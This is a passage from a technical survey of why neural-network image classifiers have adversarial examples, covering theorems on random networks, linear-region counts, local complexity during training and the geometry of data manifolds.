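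The result depends on where the new pixels came from. Tanay and Griffin interpolated them, so they repeat information about the digit that was already there, and the ordinary score grows as fast as the shift an attacker can cause. If the new pixels had nothing to do with the class but the classifier still gave them weight, their contributions to an ordinary score would partly cancel, and their total would grow only with √d, while the shift available to an attacker would still grow with d.

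Their second objection is a counterexample, a linear classifier that isn't fragile. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the support vector machine gave weights near zero to the left half and equal weights to the right half. For any of these images, the nearest point on the boundary is therefore about 35 away and has a mid-grey right half, which a person would also place between the two classes. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity in high dimension is not enough to produce adversarial examples.

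Tanay and Griffin also denied that linear classifiers on MNIST have the same problem as deep networks on photographs. The changes that fool the linear classifiers are easy to see and look like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the changes that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like meaningless fine texture. This is their weakest objection, because the comparison varies both the data and the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues had compared both kinds of classifier on MNIST and found that the linear ones needed distortions about as large as the deeper networks did. Some of the difference that Tanay and Griffin saw may therefore come from the images rather than the classifiers.

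A short calculation separates what survives from what doesn't. Measure pixel values from mid-grey, so that the constant b can be zero. The formula for the distance from an input x to a flat boundary then becomes

$$r = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\lVert w \rVert} = \lVert x \rVert\, |\cos \theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the input and the weight vector. In the half-image example, ‖x‖ is about 41 and the cosine is 0.87, which gives the distance of 35. If we keep the same images but draw the weights at random, the cosine is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01, and the boundary passes about 0.4 from the image. Spread over all 10,000 pixels, a change of that length alters each of them by about one brightness step.

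The two classifiers are equally linear and have the same number of inputs, yet one boundary is almost a hundred times as close as the other. Linearity explains why an attacker who knows the gradient can immediately find the shortest route to the boundary. That route is short only if the weight vector is also nearly perpendicular to the input, and Goodfellow and colleagues' argument does not explain why training should produce such weights. Tanay and Griffin propose that the boundary tilts along directions in which the data barely vary. In a network with random weights, chance alone produces the near-perpendicular angle, and the linearity argument has been proved for such networks.

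### Three bounds and one gradient step

The theorems concern untrained networks with random weights and a single output f(x), whose sign is the network's answer. Such a network has not learned to answer correctly, so "adversarial example" here means only that a relatively short step from an input changes the sign.

The proof in Daniely and Mehalel (2026), *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, shows the structure most clearly. It covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. For a fixed input x whose entries are at most 1 in size, three statements hold with high probability over the random weights:

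- The score is bounded: |f(x)| ≤ a.
- The gradient is not small: ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C.
- The gradient barely changes nearby: anywhere within a distance 2a/C of x, it differs from ∇f(x) by at most C/3.

The numbers a and C may depend on the network's depth and type of unit but not on d. If the score is positive and we move straight against the gradient at x, the score initially falls at a rate of at least C. The gradient changes by at most C/3, so the rate stays at or above 2C/3 throughout the move. After a distance of 2a/C, the score has fallen by at least 4a/3. This is more than its largest possible starting value, so the score is now negative.

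An input with d entries, mostly around 1 in size, has length about √d, so a step of constant length is a fraction of order 1/√d of the input's length. For a typical ImageNet network, which takes 150,528 input values, 1/√d is about a quarter of one percent, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. No general result of this kind could guarantee a much shorter step, because even a linear classifier with random weights requires a step of order ‖x‖/√d.

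The bound on the score is easier to prove because it follows from standard results on sums of many random terms. Showing that the gradient stays steady is harder, because every unit's slope can change as the input moves. Daniely and Mehalel bound the total effect of these changes by a product of three factors. Two are constants that reflect how much the convolutional layers can stretch a signal and how much the units' slopes change. The third depends on the largest single entry of the gradient and shrinks towards zero as the number of positions in the image grows. When no coordinate accounts for much of the gradient, local changes in slope cannot add up to a large change overall.

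Daniely and Mehalel did most of their technical work on the stretching factor. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so it contains far fewer independent random numbers than its size suggests. They split the layer's input into small sets of spatial frequencies that the layer acts on separately, then applied standard random-matrix theory to each set.

The theorem guarantees success with probability at least 0.95 if the depth is fixed and the number of channels (values per position) does not increase too much from one layer to the next. The input and later layers must also have more channels than a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. The constant is unspecified and a colour photograph has only three channels, so it is unclear whether the theorem covers photographs. It does not cover ReLU networks, because the proof requires units with a continuous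 second derivative and the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. It does cover smooth approximations of ReLU, and Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU itself.

### From shrinking layers to convolutional networks

Earlier theorems of this kind do cover ReLU networks. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that in most random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower from input to output, most inputs x have an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that following the gradient finds it. Requiring the layers to narrow was a serious restriction, since many networks have layers wider than their input.

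Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough. In their setting, the input has length √d, the score is typically about 1, and the step has length about 1. They extended the result to much wider networks, but only those with two layers and a width that does not grow exponentially with d.

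Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, studied deeper ReLU networks. Their proof has to handle the jumps in the gradient that occur whenever a unit switches on or off. These jumps are harmless in a wide network because each unit contributes so little. As a rough estimate, in a two-layer network with d = 3,072 inputs, a step of length 1 turns an input of length √d by about 1/55 of a radian, which switches roughly one hidden unit in 170. About half of the units are on, so the switching changes the gradient by only about a tenth of its length. That is well within the third that Daniely and Mehalel's argument allows, even though the step crosses between linear pieces many times if the layer is wide.

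For a network with ℓ hidden layers, Bartlett and colleagues' theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, a step along the gradient changes the sign at a relative length of at most

$$\frac{\lVert x' - x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} \le c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

The constant c grows exponentially with ℓ, so the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Some limit on depth is provably unavoidable. If the number of layers grows like a power of d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function and has no adversarial examples, so at least one of the three bounds must fail. Depth can therefore remove fragility, but in this case it also makes the network useless.

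The limits on width left open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, ruled this out for fully connected networks. Their result places no upper limit on width and covers almost any continuous activation function, including ReLU. They also needed to show only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, the one direction the attack uses, rather than in every direction around the input.

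Even this is awkward to prove because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the score. Montanari and Wu got around this by using the fact that the first layer's sums at x depend only on how the weights act on x. How the weights act on perpendicular directions is still random and independent of those sums. The gradient of a two-layer network is therefore a random vector perpendicular to x, with length of order 1, plus a component along x with length of order only 1/√d. This proves, for a network with a hidden layer, that the cosine between the gradient and x is small, which the linear argument was missing.

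Convolutional networks were the last to be covered, when *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth, with no upper limit on width. The proof uses a general fact about the geometry of large regions in high-dimensional spaces. As Montanari and Wu remark, arguments of this type explain why adversarial examples are common but not why they are so easy to find, and Daniely gives no method for finding them. The distance within which he guarantees an adversarial example can also be larger than necessary, because for some inputs it shrinks only as the number of channels at each position grows. Daniely and Mehalel's 2026 theorem removed both shortcomings, but it excludes ReLU and restores some limits on width.

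A further result shows that random ReLU networks are not much more fragile than random linear classifiers. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, bounded the steepest slope that a random network has anywhere. For very wide networks with L hidden layers and no added constants, it is of order

$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}$$

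when the weights are scaled so that a typical score is about ‖x‖. Dividing the score by the slope shows that the boundary is usually no closer than about ‖x‖/√(d ln(eL)), up to a constant. With ten layers, depth brings this limit only 1.8 times closer than with one. Random networks therefore do not behave like the worst case in Szegedy and colleagues' bound for AlexNet, which multiplied a separate factor for each layer. The proof requires enormous widths, however: for ten layers, they are on the order of millions of times d, again up to a constant.

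### Chosen flips and random flips

Black-and-white inputs make it possible to count changes instead of measuring them. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied random networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes. They asked how many bits one has to flip before the answer changes. For wide ReLU networks, the nearest string with a different answer is on average at least

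$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi \ln n}}$$

flips away. If one flips bits in random order, the average number needed grows in proportion to n. In simulations of networks with two hidden layers, it was about 0.33n.

| Length of string, n | Chosen flips, from the formula | Random flips, at 0.33n | Chosen flips as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 33 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 330 | 0.48% |
| 10,000 | 13 | 3,300 | 0.13% |
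| 1,000,000 | 107 | 330,000 | 0.011% |

Longer strings need more flips, but these make up a smaller share of their bits. Both results follow from a rough calculation in the same paper. If the scores are scaled so that a typical one has size 1, flipping one bit changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of up to 2/√n, or 0.063 for 1,000 bits. Under random flips the score follows a random walk, so after h flips it has typically moved by 2√(h/n). This distance matches the size of the original score after about n/4 flips, or 250 for 1,000 bits.

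An attacker instead picks the bit with the greatest effect. The largest of n random amounts is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations from the average, so the best single flip moves the score by about 0.23. A little over four such flips are enough, because they all push the score the same way. The attacker benefits both from choosing bits with large effects and from avoiding cancellation. Avoiding cancellation is also why the sign step works on a linear classifier.

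De Palma and colleagues presented these numbers as evidence that random networks are robust. They compared the networks with a rule that assigns each string a class by coin toss. Under that rule, the nearest string with a different class is typically one flip away, and random flipping changes the class after two flips on average. Random networks do far better because nearby strings receive strongly correlated scores. This smoothness makes a network stable under random flips, but it also gives an attacker a consistent slope to follow.

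*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) extended the same group's work to inputs with continuous values. It proved that in very wide random networks, the distance from an input x to the boundary is, with high probability, at least of order ‖x‖/√d, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound covers most combinations of convolutional and fully connected layers, pooling and skip connections, and it matches the distance at which the other theorems show that adversarial examples exist. The paper also showed that if the layers do not reduce the size of the image, a direction chosen without looking at the weights has at most a 5% chance of meeting the boundary within the first 3% of the input's length, however large d is.

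### What training changes

Both papers by De Palma and colleagues compare random networks with trained ones. In the 2018 experiments, they turned MNIST digits into strings of 784 bits and trained 400 ReLU networks to tell odd digits from even ones, with an average test accuracy of 98.8%. For random strings, the fewest bit flips that changed a trained network's answer was still close to the 4.33 that the formula predicts for untrained networks. For real digits, the number was much higher. In a set of 20 trained networks, correctly classified test images took 10.47 flips on average, and misclassified ones took 2.30. Training had moved the decision boundary away from the data but left it about where it was in parts of the input space that contain no data.

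In their 2021 experiments, De Palma and colleagues used residual networks with continuous pixel values and measured distance as the sum of absolute changes. On MNIST, training brought the boundary closer to random images but made little difference for real digits. On CIFAR-10, they divided the ten classes into two arbitrary groups, and training cut the distance to the boundary by a factor of about three for both random and real images. They suggest that digits are easier to keep away from the boundary because they share a black background and a similar size. The CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted, with a 16.3% gap between training and test performance, and may have relied on noise-like signals.

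So training more than doubled the distance in one experiment, hardly changed it in another and cut it to a third in the last. The experiments used different networks, data and ways of measuring, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. But we cannot use a theorem about random weights to predict even whether training will increase or decrease the distance. All the distances also come from attacks that may miss the nearest boundary point, although on short bit strings the search gave nearly the same results as an exhaustive one.

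The theorems show that fragility doesn't require flawed training data, overfitting or misleading features, since a random network has seen no data. They also show that one gradient step can be enough in a network that is far from linear as a whole. They don't explain why fragility survives training. In a random network, the score is small compared with the slope because the weights are unrelated to the input. Training relates them, and could in principle move the boundary as far away as in the half-image example. De Palma and colleagues' guarantee carries over to a form of Bayesian training, but only if the correct labels come from a random network of the same kind, which labels such as "cat" and "truck" do not.

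Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear, and the evidence so far is mixed. A straight line along the gradient always reaches the boundary of a linear classifier. Sutton and colleagues' straight-line attack on trained networks usually worked on CIFAR-10 images but often failed on Fashion-MNIST ones. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from an image to its one-step adversarial example crosses many linear pieces, and treats this as refuting the linear explanation. However, a wide random ReLU network also has many pieces along such a line, and its gradient hardly changes from one to the next.

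## Does it matter how many linear pieces surround an input?

The line from an image to its one-step adversarial example can cross many linear pieces, so the pieces themselves may make a network fragile. If so, a network with fewer pieces around its inputs should be harder to fool. To test this, we have to distinguish two kinds of border.

### Where the formula changes and where the answer changes

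At an edge of a linear piece, a hidden unit switches on or off and the network's formula changes. Crossing an edge changes the slope of the scores but does not make them jump, so the answer stays the same unless the decision boundary, where the answer changes, runs through the same place.

In the two-input network, moving from (0.4, 0.4) to (−0.1, 0.4) crosses an edge. The formula changes from x₁ + x₂ − 1 to x₂ − 1, but the answer is B at both points. Moving from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6) stays inside one piece and changes the answer from B to A.

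Some papers use "decision boundary" for both the borders between classes and the borders between linear pieces. Nolte and colleagues plotted the pieces of a small network around a handwritten 9 and called every line in the plot a decision boundary. Each line represents a yes-or-no test in a decision tree they had built from the network, and only some of the lines separate 9s from other digits. They found an adversarial example, which the network classified as a 5, in a neighbouring piece. But an adversarial example can also be in the same piece as the original input. A linear classifier has only one piece, covering the whole input space, and can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

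### Reaching any class through a few coordinates

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) asked why an attacker can make a network predict any chosen class, not just some wrong class. They measured the size of a change by how many coordinates it alters, regardless of how far each one moves.

The analysis starts with a classifier simpler than a network, in which h flat surfaces cut the input space into cells and each cell has a label. Each surface is the set of points where a linear expression equals zero, so we can identify a cell by the signs of the h expressions inside it. We can write these expressions together as $Mx + b$, where M has one row per surface and one column per input coordinate. The theorem shows that we can move from any point in one cell to some point in another by changing at most k coordinates if some linear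 combination of at most k columns of M has exactly the signs of the target cell.

The proof is short. Let δ be the change that combines those columns, so that Mδ has the target signs. Moving from x to x + tδ gives

$$M(x + t\delta) + b = (Mx + b) + t\,M\delta$$

As t grows, the last term outweighs the first in every row, and all h signs eventually become those of the target cell.

Such a combination is easy to find in high dimension if the signs in M are random and balanced, as Shamir and colleagues assume. A single column has the right h signs with probability 1/2ʰ, so changing one coordinate is likely to be enough only when d exceeds 2ʰ, or about a million for 20 surfaces. Changing two coordinates works with far fewer dimensions, because mixing two columns in different proportions produces 2h sign patterns. The roughly d²/2 pairs of columns therefore produce about d²h patterns. This equals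 the 2ʰ possible patterns when d is about √(2ʰ/h), or only 229 for 20 surfaces.

The estimate ignores overlaps between pairs. In a trial with 20 surfaces and d = 250, the pairs covered about 35% of the possible patterns, half of what independent pairs would have covered, but the coverage rose quickly for larger d. Twenty surfaces can make more than a million cells, yet in a space the size of an MNIST image, changing two coordinates should usually be enough to move between any two of them. This requires the number of surfaces to be small. If every coordinate is below 1 in one cell and above 2 in another, an attacker has to change all of them, but defining those two cells takes 2d surfaces.

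A deep network has far too many edges for this count, so Shamir and colleagues gave a separate construction. For a network with ten classes, it works as follows:

1. Take the original image x and any input y that the network assigns to the target class. Move along the straight line from x to y and record the ten scores. They trace a path of straight segments in a ten-dimensional space of scores.
2. Choose ten pixels of x that may change, and freeze the others.
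3. Within one linear piece, the scores depend on the ten free pixels through a ten-by-ten matrix. This matrix almost always has an inverse, so each small step along the path of scores corresponds to exactly one change in the ten pixels.
4. Make these changes until the altered image reaches an edge of its piece. Work out the matrix for the next piece and continue.
5. Stop when the ten scores are equal to those of y.

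The same ten pixels change at every step, so the final image differs from x in at most ten pixels. This limit depends on the number of classes. More layers or linear pieces can make the route longer, but they don't change the limit.

The route can also get stuck if, after it crosses an edge, following the new formula leads straight back across. An eleventh free pixel fixes this, because a whole line of pixel changes then produces the desired scores, and part of that line lies beyond the edge. The steps may also shrink so quickly that they never reach the target. Shamir and colleagues have not proved that the extra pixel prevents this, but choosing points on the line at random overcame the problem in their experiment.

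That experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and 95.72% accuracy on MNIST. A randomised version of the construction, run 1,000 times, could change only the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images. Many runs got stuck, but the successful ones turned an image of a 7 into each of the other nine digits. When the search could change only ten pixels, it found no adversarial examples. These results agree with the prediction, but one shallow network and one digit are weak evidence for a claim about networks of any depth.

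The main limitation is that the changes can be too large. In the theorem's proof, t may grow without bound, and the construction for networks also lets pixels leave the range allowed in an image. In the linear classifier with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.05 shifted the score by 3.9. A single pixel would have to change by 39 to produce the same shift, but its whole range is 1. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their analysis doesn't apply directly to images. It also fails for Euclidean distance, because many tiny steps in the same few coordinates can add up to a long one.

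They conjectured that adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs, cannot remove these examples because it changes neither the number of classes nor the network's piecewise linear form. Even if they are right, adversarial training could move the boundary farther away in Euclidean distance. The construction explains why changing a few coordinates is enough to reach any class, but not why the boundary is so close in Euclidean distance.

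### How many pieces a network has

By the theorem in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, the largest possible number of pieces for d inputs and L hidden layers of n units each, with n at least d, is at least of order

$$\left(\frac{n}{d}\right)^{(L-1)d} n^{d}$$

Leaving aside constant factors, a network with two inputs and five layers of ten units can have about 39 million linear pieces (5⁸ × 10²). If all 50 units are in one layer, the maximum is on the order of 2,500 (50²).

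Trained networks have far fewer pieces than the maximum possible for deep networks. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the average number of on-off patterns in a randomly initialised network is at most about the number of units raised to the power d, whatever the depth. For 50 units and two inputs, this is again 2,500, so a typical deep network has no more pieces than a shallow network of the same size could have. The numbers they measured were close to this bound before and during training, even when the networks had to memorise their data, which should increase the number.

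For images, the bound is too loose to rule anything out. With 784 inputs and 800 units, it is 800⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²²⁷⁶, but 800 units that are each either on or off can form at most 2⁸⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴¹, patterns. Most of the pieces may also be far from any image. If pieces affect robustness, they probably do so through how close their edges are to particular inputs.

### A safe radius from two distances

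Let uᵢ be the sum of hidden unit i at an input x, and sⱼ the lead over rival class j, with gradients gᵢ and wⱼ. Both are linear within the piece around x, so the distance formula for a flat surface gives two distances:

$$r_{\text{edge}} = \min_i \frac{|u_i(x)|}{\lVert g_i \rVert}, \qquad r_{\text{flat}} = \min_j \frac{s_j(x)}{\lVert w_j \rVert}$$

The first is the distance to the nearest surface where a unit switches. The second, r_flat, is the distance at which another class's score would equal the predicted class's score if the local formula held everywhere. A change to the input that is shorter than both distances cannot alter the prediction. If r_flat is the smaller of the two, it is the exact distance to the decision boundary, as it was at (0.4, 0.4).

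The guaranteed radius can be much smaller than the distance to the decision boundary, because a nearby edge limits what we can prove from one linear piece without bringing the boundary closer. At the point (2, 0.1) in the two-input network, r_flat is 0.78, but r_edge is only 0.1 because the second unit switches off where x₂ reaches zero. The guaranteed radius is therefore 0.1, while the nearest point on the decision boundary, (1, 0), is about 1.0 away.

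Croce and colleagues added a term to the training objective that enlarges both distances. This significantly increased the robustness they could prove with a separate certification method, and the increase was even larger with a combinatorial solver. They could also calculate the exact smallest adversarial change for some test inputs to large networks.

Part of this gain may come from robustness being easier to prove. A solver that tracks which units are on or off has fewer cases to check when few units can switch near the input, even if the decision boundary is no further away. The added term also pushes the boundary away directly, so the experiment shows that enlarging the two distances together is useful, but it cannot show that larger pieces make a network more robust.

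### Edges that move away from the data

Ordinary training can also enlarge the linear pieces around the data if it continues for long enough. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked this in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* using local complexity, the number of hidden units that switch within a tiny neighbourhood of an input. In their standard setting, they step 0.005 forwards and backwards from the input along each of 25 random perpendicular directions. They then pass these 50 points through the network and count the units whose sums are positive at some points and negative at others.

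They also attacked the networks throughout training with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small gradient steps while keeping every input value within ε of the original. They used values of ε from 0.03 to 0.20.

Humayun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST digits for 100,000 steps. Local complexity around the data first fell, then rose, and began to fall again after about 10,000 steps. Accuracy under attack started to rise at about the same time, long after the network had learned to classify unaltered test digits. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 also began to withstand attacks after about 10,000 steps. After 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. They call this delayed robustness and regard it as a form of grokking, in which a network improves on new inputs long after it has fitted its training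 data.

This would be a remarkable result for networks that never trained on adversarial examples, so the quality of the attack matters. If the scores become nearly flat around an image, an attack that follows the gradient may fail even though the boundary is close. Humayun and colleagues report that accuracy also rose under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, which makes it less likely that flat scores explain the result.

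The edges between linear pieces concentrate around the decision boundary rather than disappearing, which Humayun and colleagues call region migration. In a network whose initial weights were eight times their usual size, they counted the pieces in four flat slices of equal area after 95,381 training steps. Two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 pieces, and two further away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

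The neighbourhoods that Humayun and colleagues measured are much smaller than the attacks. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.03 moves the input a Euclidean distance of 0.84, about 170 times their step of 0.005. Local complexity at the smaller scale describes only the very beginning of the path from the original input to the adversarial example, although they found similar trends in larger neighbourhoods.

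Wider and deeper networks became robust earlier, as did networks trained on more data. When the labels were random, however, more data delayed the migration. The most informative change was adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's sums using their average and spread over a batch of inputs. This keeps the sums centred, so the edges stay close to the data. With batch normalisation, two kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 became robust much later or not at all.

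### Fewer edges and smaller gradients

Humayun and colleagues had no theory of why the edges move. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, supplied part of one. They add random noise to each unit's switching threshold and define local complexity as the average density of edges at the data. It is approximately

$$\mathrm{LC} \approx \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert \nabla z_i(x) \rVert \; \rho_i(z_i(x))\,\big]$$

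where zᵢ is a unit's weighted sum and ρᵢ is the bell curve of its noisy threshold. The sum leaves out units that cannot affect the output at x. A unit adds most to the density when its sum is close to the threshold and changes quickly with the input.

Their main theorem for robustness relates this density to TV, the average length of the output's gradient over the data:

$$\mathrm{TV}\cdot\frac{L\,c}{C} - \text{corrections} \;\le\; \mathrm{LC}$$

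L is the number of layers, c depends on the noise, and C is the steepest slope of the part of the network after any given layer. If C and the corrections stay the same while the density of edges falls, the upper limit on the average gradient falls too.

A small average gradient makes it harder for an attack to find a useful direction, but Patel and Montúfar prove that it rules out adversarial examples only for networks with a single input. On a line, an attacker has to pass through every point between the start and the boundary, so the fall in the score must contribute to the average gradient if the data cover that whole stretch. In many dimensions, the attacker can take a steep, narrow route that contributes almost nothing to the average.

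Patel and Montúfar also trained a network of the same size on 1,000 MNIST digits, with initial weights twice the usual size. Late in training, the density of edges and the average gradient both fell while accuracy under attack rose. With initial weights of the usual size, density and accuracy under attack changed in the same way, but the average gradient sometimes increased. They attribute the increase to a larger C, so the theorem still holds. But in the runs where the average gradient increased, a smaller gradient cannot explain the network's robustness.

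They saw similar trends on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but these tests were limited because fully connected networks perform poorly on photographs. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) repeated the main observation with AutoAttack on an MNIST network and two language models, including Pythia 160M. The attack limits ranged from 0.03 for MNIST to 0.001 for Pythia. In all three models, local complexity fell and robustness rose as massive activations (a few internal values far larger than the rest) appeared.

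### Is the link causal?

Humayun and colleagues found that the second fall in local complexity always came before the rise in robustness, which is compatible with a causal link. The batch normalisation experiment is stronger evidence because it intervened on the edges. But batch normalisation also rescales the signals in every layer, so it may change the leads and gradients that determine the boundary distance.

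The number of edges cannot be the cause by itself. We could add a thousand hidden units to a trained network, with thresholds that make them switch close to the test images and with extremely small outgoing weights. This would put many more edges around each image but hardly change the scores or the decision boundary. We can also build a ReLU network in which every unit is on for every image. This network has no edges near the data, so it behaves like a linear classifier there, and it can be just as fragile. Edges therefore matter at most through how much the slope changes across them, and in wide random networks the slope hardly changes from one piece to the next.

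A more plausible explanation is that the same change in the scores moves the edges and makes the network robust. Humayun and colleagues' maps show the steepest pieces at the decision boundary. If training makes the scores flat around the data and steep at the boundary, the scores must bend in between, and a ReLU network can bend only at edges. The edges would then gather near the boundary as a by-product. This alone would not make the network robust, because a boundary can become steeper without moving. The leads around the data would also have to grow relative to the slopes between the data and the boundary.

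The size of the weights could be another common cause. Patel and Montúfar proved that the size of the weights limits the density of edges, and smaller weights also limit how steep the scores can be. When they trained a shallow network on MNIST, stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, generally went with a lower density at the end of training. Humayun and colleagues found no consistent effect of weight decay on when the edges moved. They also saw delayed robustness in networks trained without weight decay, so the penalty cannot be the whole cause.

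A direct test would change the density of edges near the data while keeping the leads and gradients fixed. None of these experiments did that, so edge density is a sign that a network is becoming robust, but it has not yet been shown to cause robustness.

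## Why does training leave the boundary close to the data?

Training adjusts a network based only on its scores at the training inputs. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black in nearly every image, so a linear classifier's training loss is almost the same whether its weight on a corner pixel is 0 or 100. An attacker can still brighten that pixel, and if the weight is 100, brightening it by 0.05 shifts the score by 5.

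The same freedom exists in less obvious directions. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so researchers often assume that these images lie near a data manifold, a low-dimensional set within the input space. Thickening a pen stroke moves a digit along the manifold, while most other combinations of pixel changes move it off. The training loss strongly constrains how the scores change along the manifold, but only weakly constrains how they change off it. The boundary can therefore pass close to the data, but this doesn't explain why training would put it there.

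### Tilting along thin directions

Tanay and Griffin show that a flat boundary can tilt towards the data without changing how the classifier labels them. Suppose inputs have two coordinates. The first lies between 0.5 and 1.5 in class A, and between −1.5 and −0.5 in class B. The second lies between −0.005 and 0.005 in both classes, so the data lie almost on a line.

The boundary x₁ = 0 separates the classes and is 1 away from the point (1, 0). Replacing it with x₁ + 50x₂ = 0 leaves every input in the same class, because on the data |50x₂| is at most 0.25 and |x₁| is at least 0.5. But the new boundary is only 1/√(1 + 50²), or about 0.02, away from (1, 0). An attacker can cross it with a change almost entirely in the second coordinate.

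The thickness of the data limits how far the boundary can tilt. If we replace 50 with a number above 100, the classifier begins to make mistakes, so the boundary can't come much closer than 0.01 to the point (1, 0). Thinner data would allow the boundary to come closer.

For data with a bell-curve distribution, Tanay and Griffin calculated how many answers a tilt changes. Let v₁ be the variance along the original direction and v₂ the variance along the thin one. Tilting a boundary through the centre of the data from angle θ₁ to θ₂ changes a share

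$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_2}{v_1}}\,\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_2}{v_1}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

of the answers. If v₂ is a millionth of v₁, a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of them. For an input in the middle of the thin direction, the same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer.

The calculation shows that tilting reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't explain why a classifier would tilt. Tanay and Griffin mainly attribute the tilt to overfitting. They returned to the half-image problem, where the right half of each picture is black or white, and replaced 5% of the pictures with pure noise. A support vector machine that was allowed to misclassify some training pictures stayed within 3 degrees of the direction that joins the two class averages. When they required it to classify every training picture correctly,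 including the noise, it tilted strongly. Barely visible changes were then enough to make it misclassify pictures. These changes looked like meaningless fine texture, as they do for GoogLeNet, even though this classifier was linear.

Regularisation penalises a classifier for fitting the training data too closely. In an experiment on MNIST 3s and 7s, the angle between the direction perpendicular to the boundary and the line joining the class averages grew from about 4 degrees under the strongest penalty to 83 degrees under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty and rose again when the penalty was weak.

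If overfitting caused the tilt, fragile networks should do badly on test images, but many of them do well. Tanay and Griffin also allow that the most accurate classifier may itself be tilted, because a direction in which the images vary little can still help distinguish the classes. In that case, making the classifier less fragile would also make it less accurate. Their analysis covers only linear classifiers, so it doesn't show which case applies to deep networks.

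### The number of directions off the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a key source of fragility is the codimension of the data manifold, which is the number of directions perpendicular to it. A k-dimensional manifold in d-dimensional space has codimension d − k, so a flat sheet has codimension 1 in three dimensions and 3,070 in 3,072 dimensions. To withstand every change of length up to ε, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and this tube extends in all d dimensions.

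Training examples give a classifier very little information about the tube, the set of points within ε of the data. Suppose the data fill a flat two-dimensional patch and the training examples form a square grid, just dense enough for every point of the patch to lie within ε of an example. Balls of radius ε around the examples then cover the whole patch, but by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound they cover at most π/d of the tube in d dimensions, which is 31% when d is 10 and 0.1% when d is 3,072. This is because in high dimension nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface, where a point is within ε of a training example only if it sits almost directly above one.

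A classifier that is right on all these balls could therefore be wrong almost everywhere else in the tube, but it doesn't have to be. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart and every point on the manifold is within δ of an example of its own class. If we move a point on the manifold by ε, it is at most ε + δ from an example of its own class and at least 2r − ε from any example of another class. The classifier still labels it correctly as long as δ is less than 2(r − ε), and d doesn't appear in this condition. High codimension gives a classifier more ways to be fragile, but something about networks must make them fragile where nearest-neighbour classifiers are not.

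Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, so the best boundary is 1 away from both. They added coordinates that were zero for every input and retrained the networks 20 times. On average, the networks became steadily easier to fool as the number of extra coordinates grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier correctly classified almost all of the networks' adversarial examples.

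They also measured how close the adversarial changes were to being perpendicular to the circles. The table includes the share of random directions that would pass the same test.

| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

These angles are weaker evidence than they look, and the steady loss of robustness is better evidence. At codimension 1, the perpendicular direction leads straight to the other circle, so adversarial changes would point that way even with the best boundary. At codimension 500, nearly every direction is close to perpendicular, and the adversarial changes are slightly less perpendicular than chance would predict.

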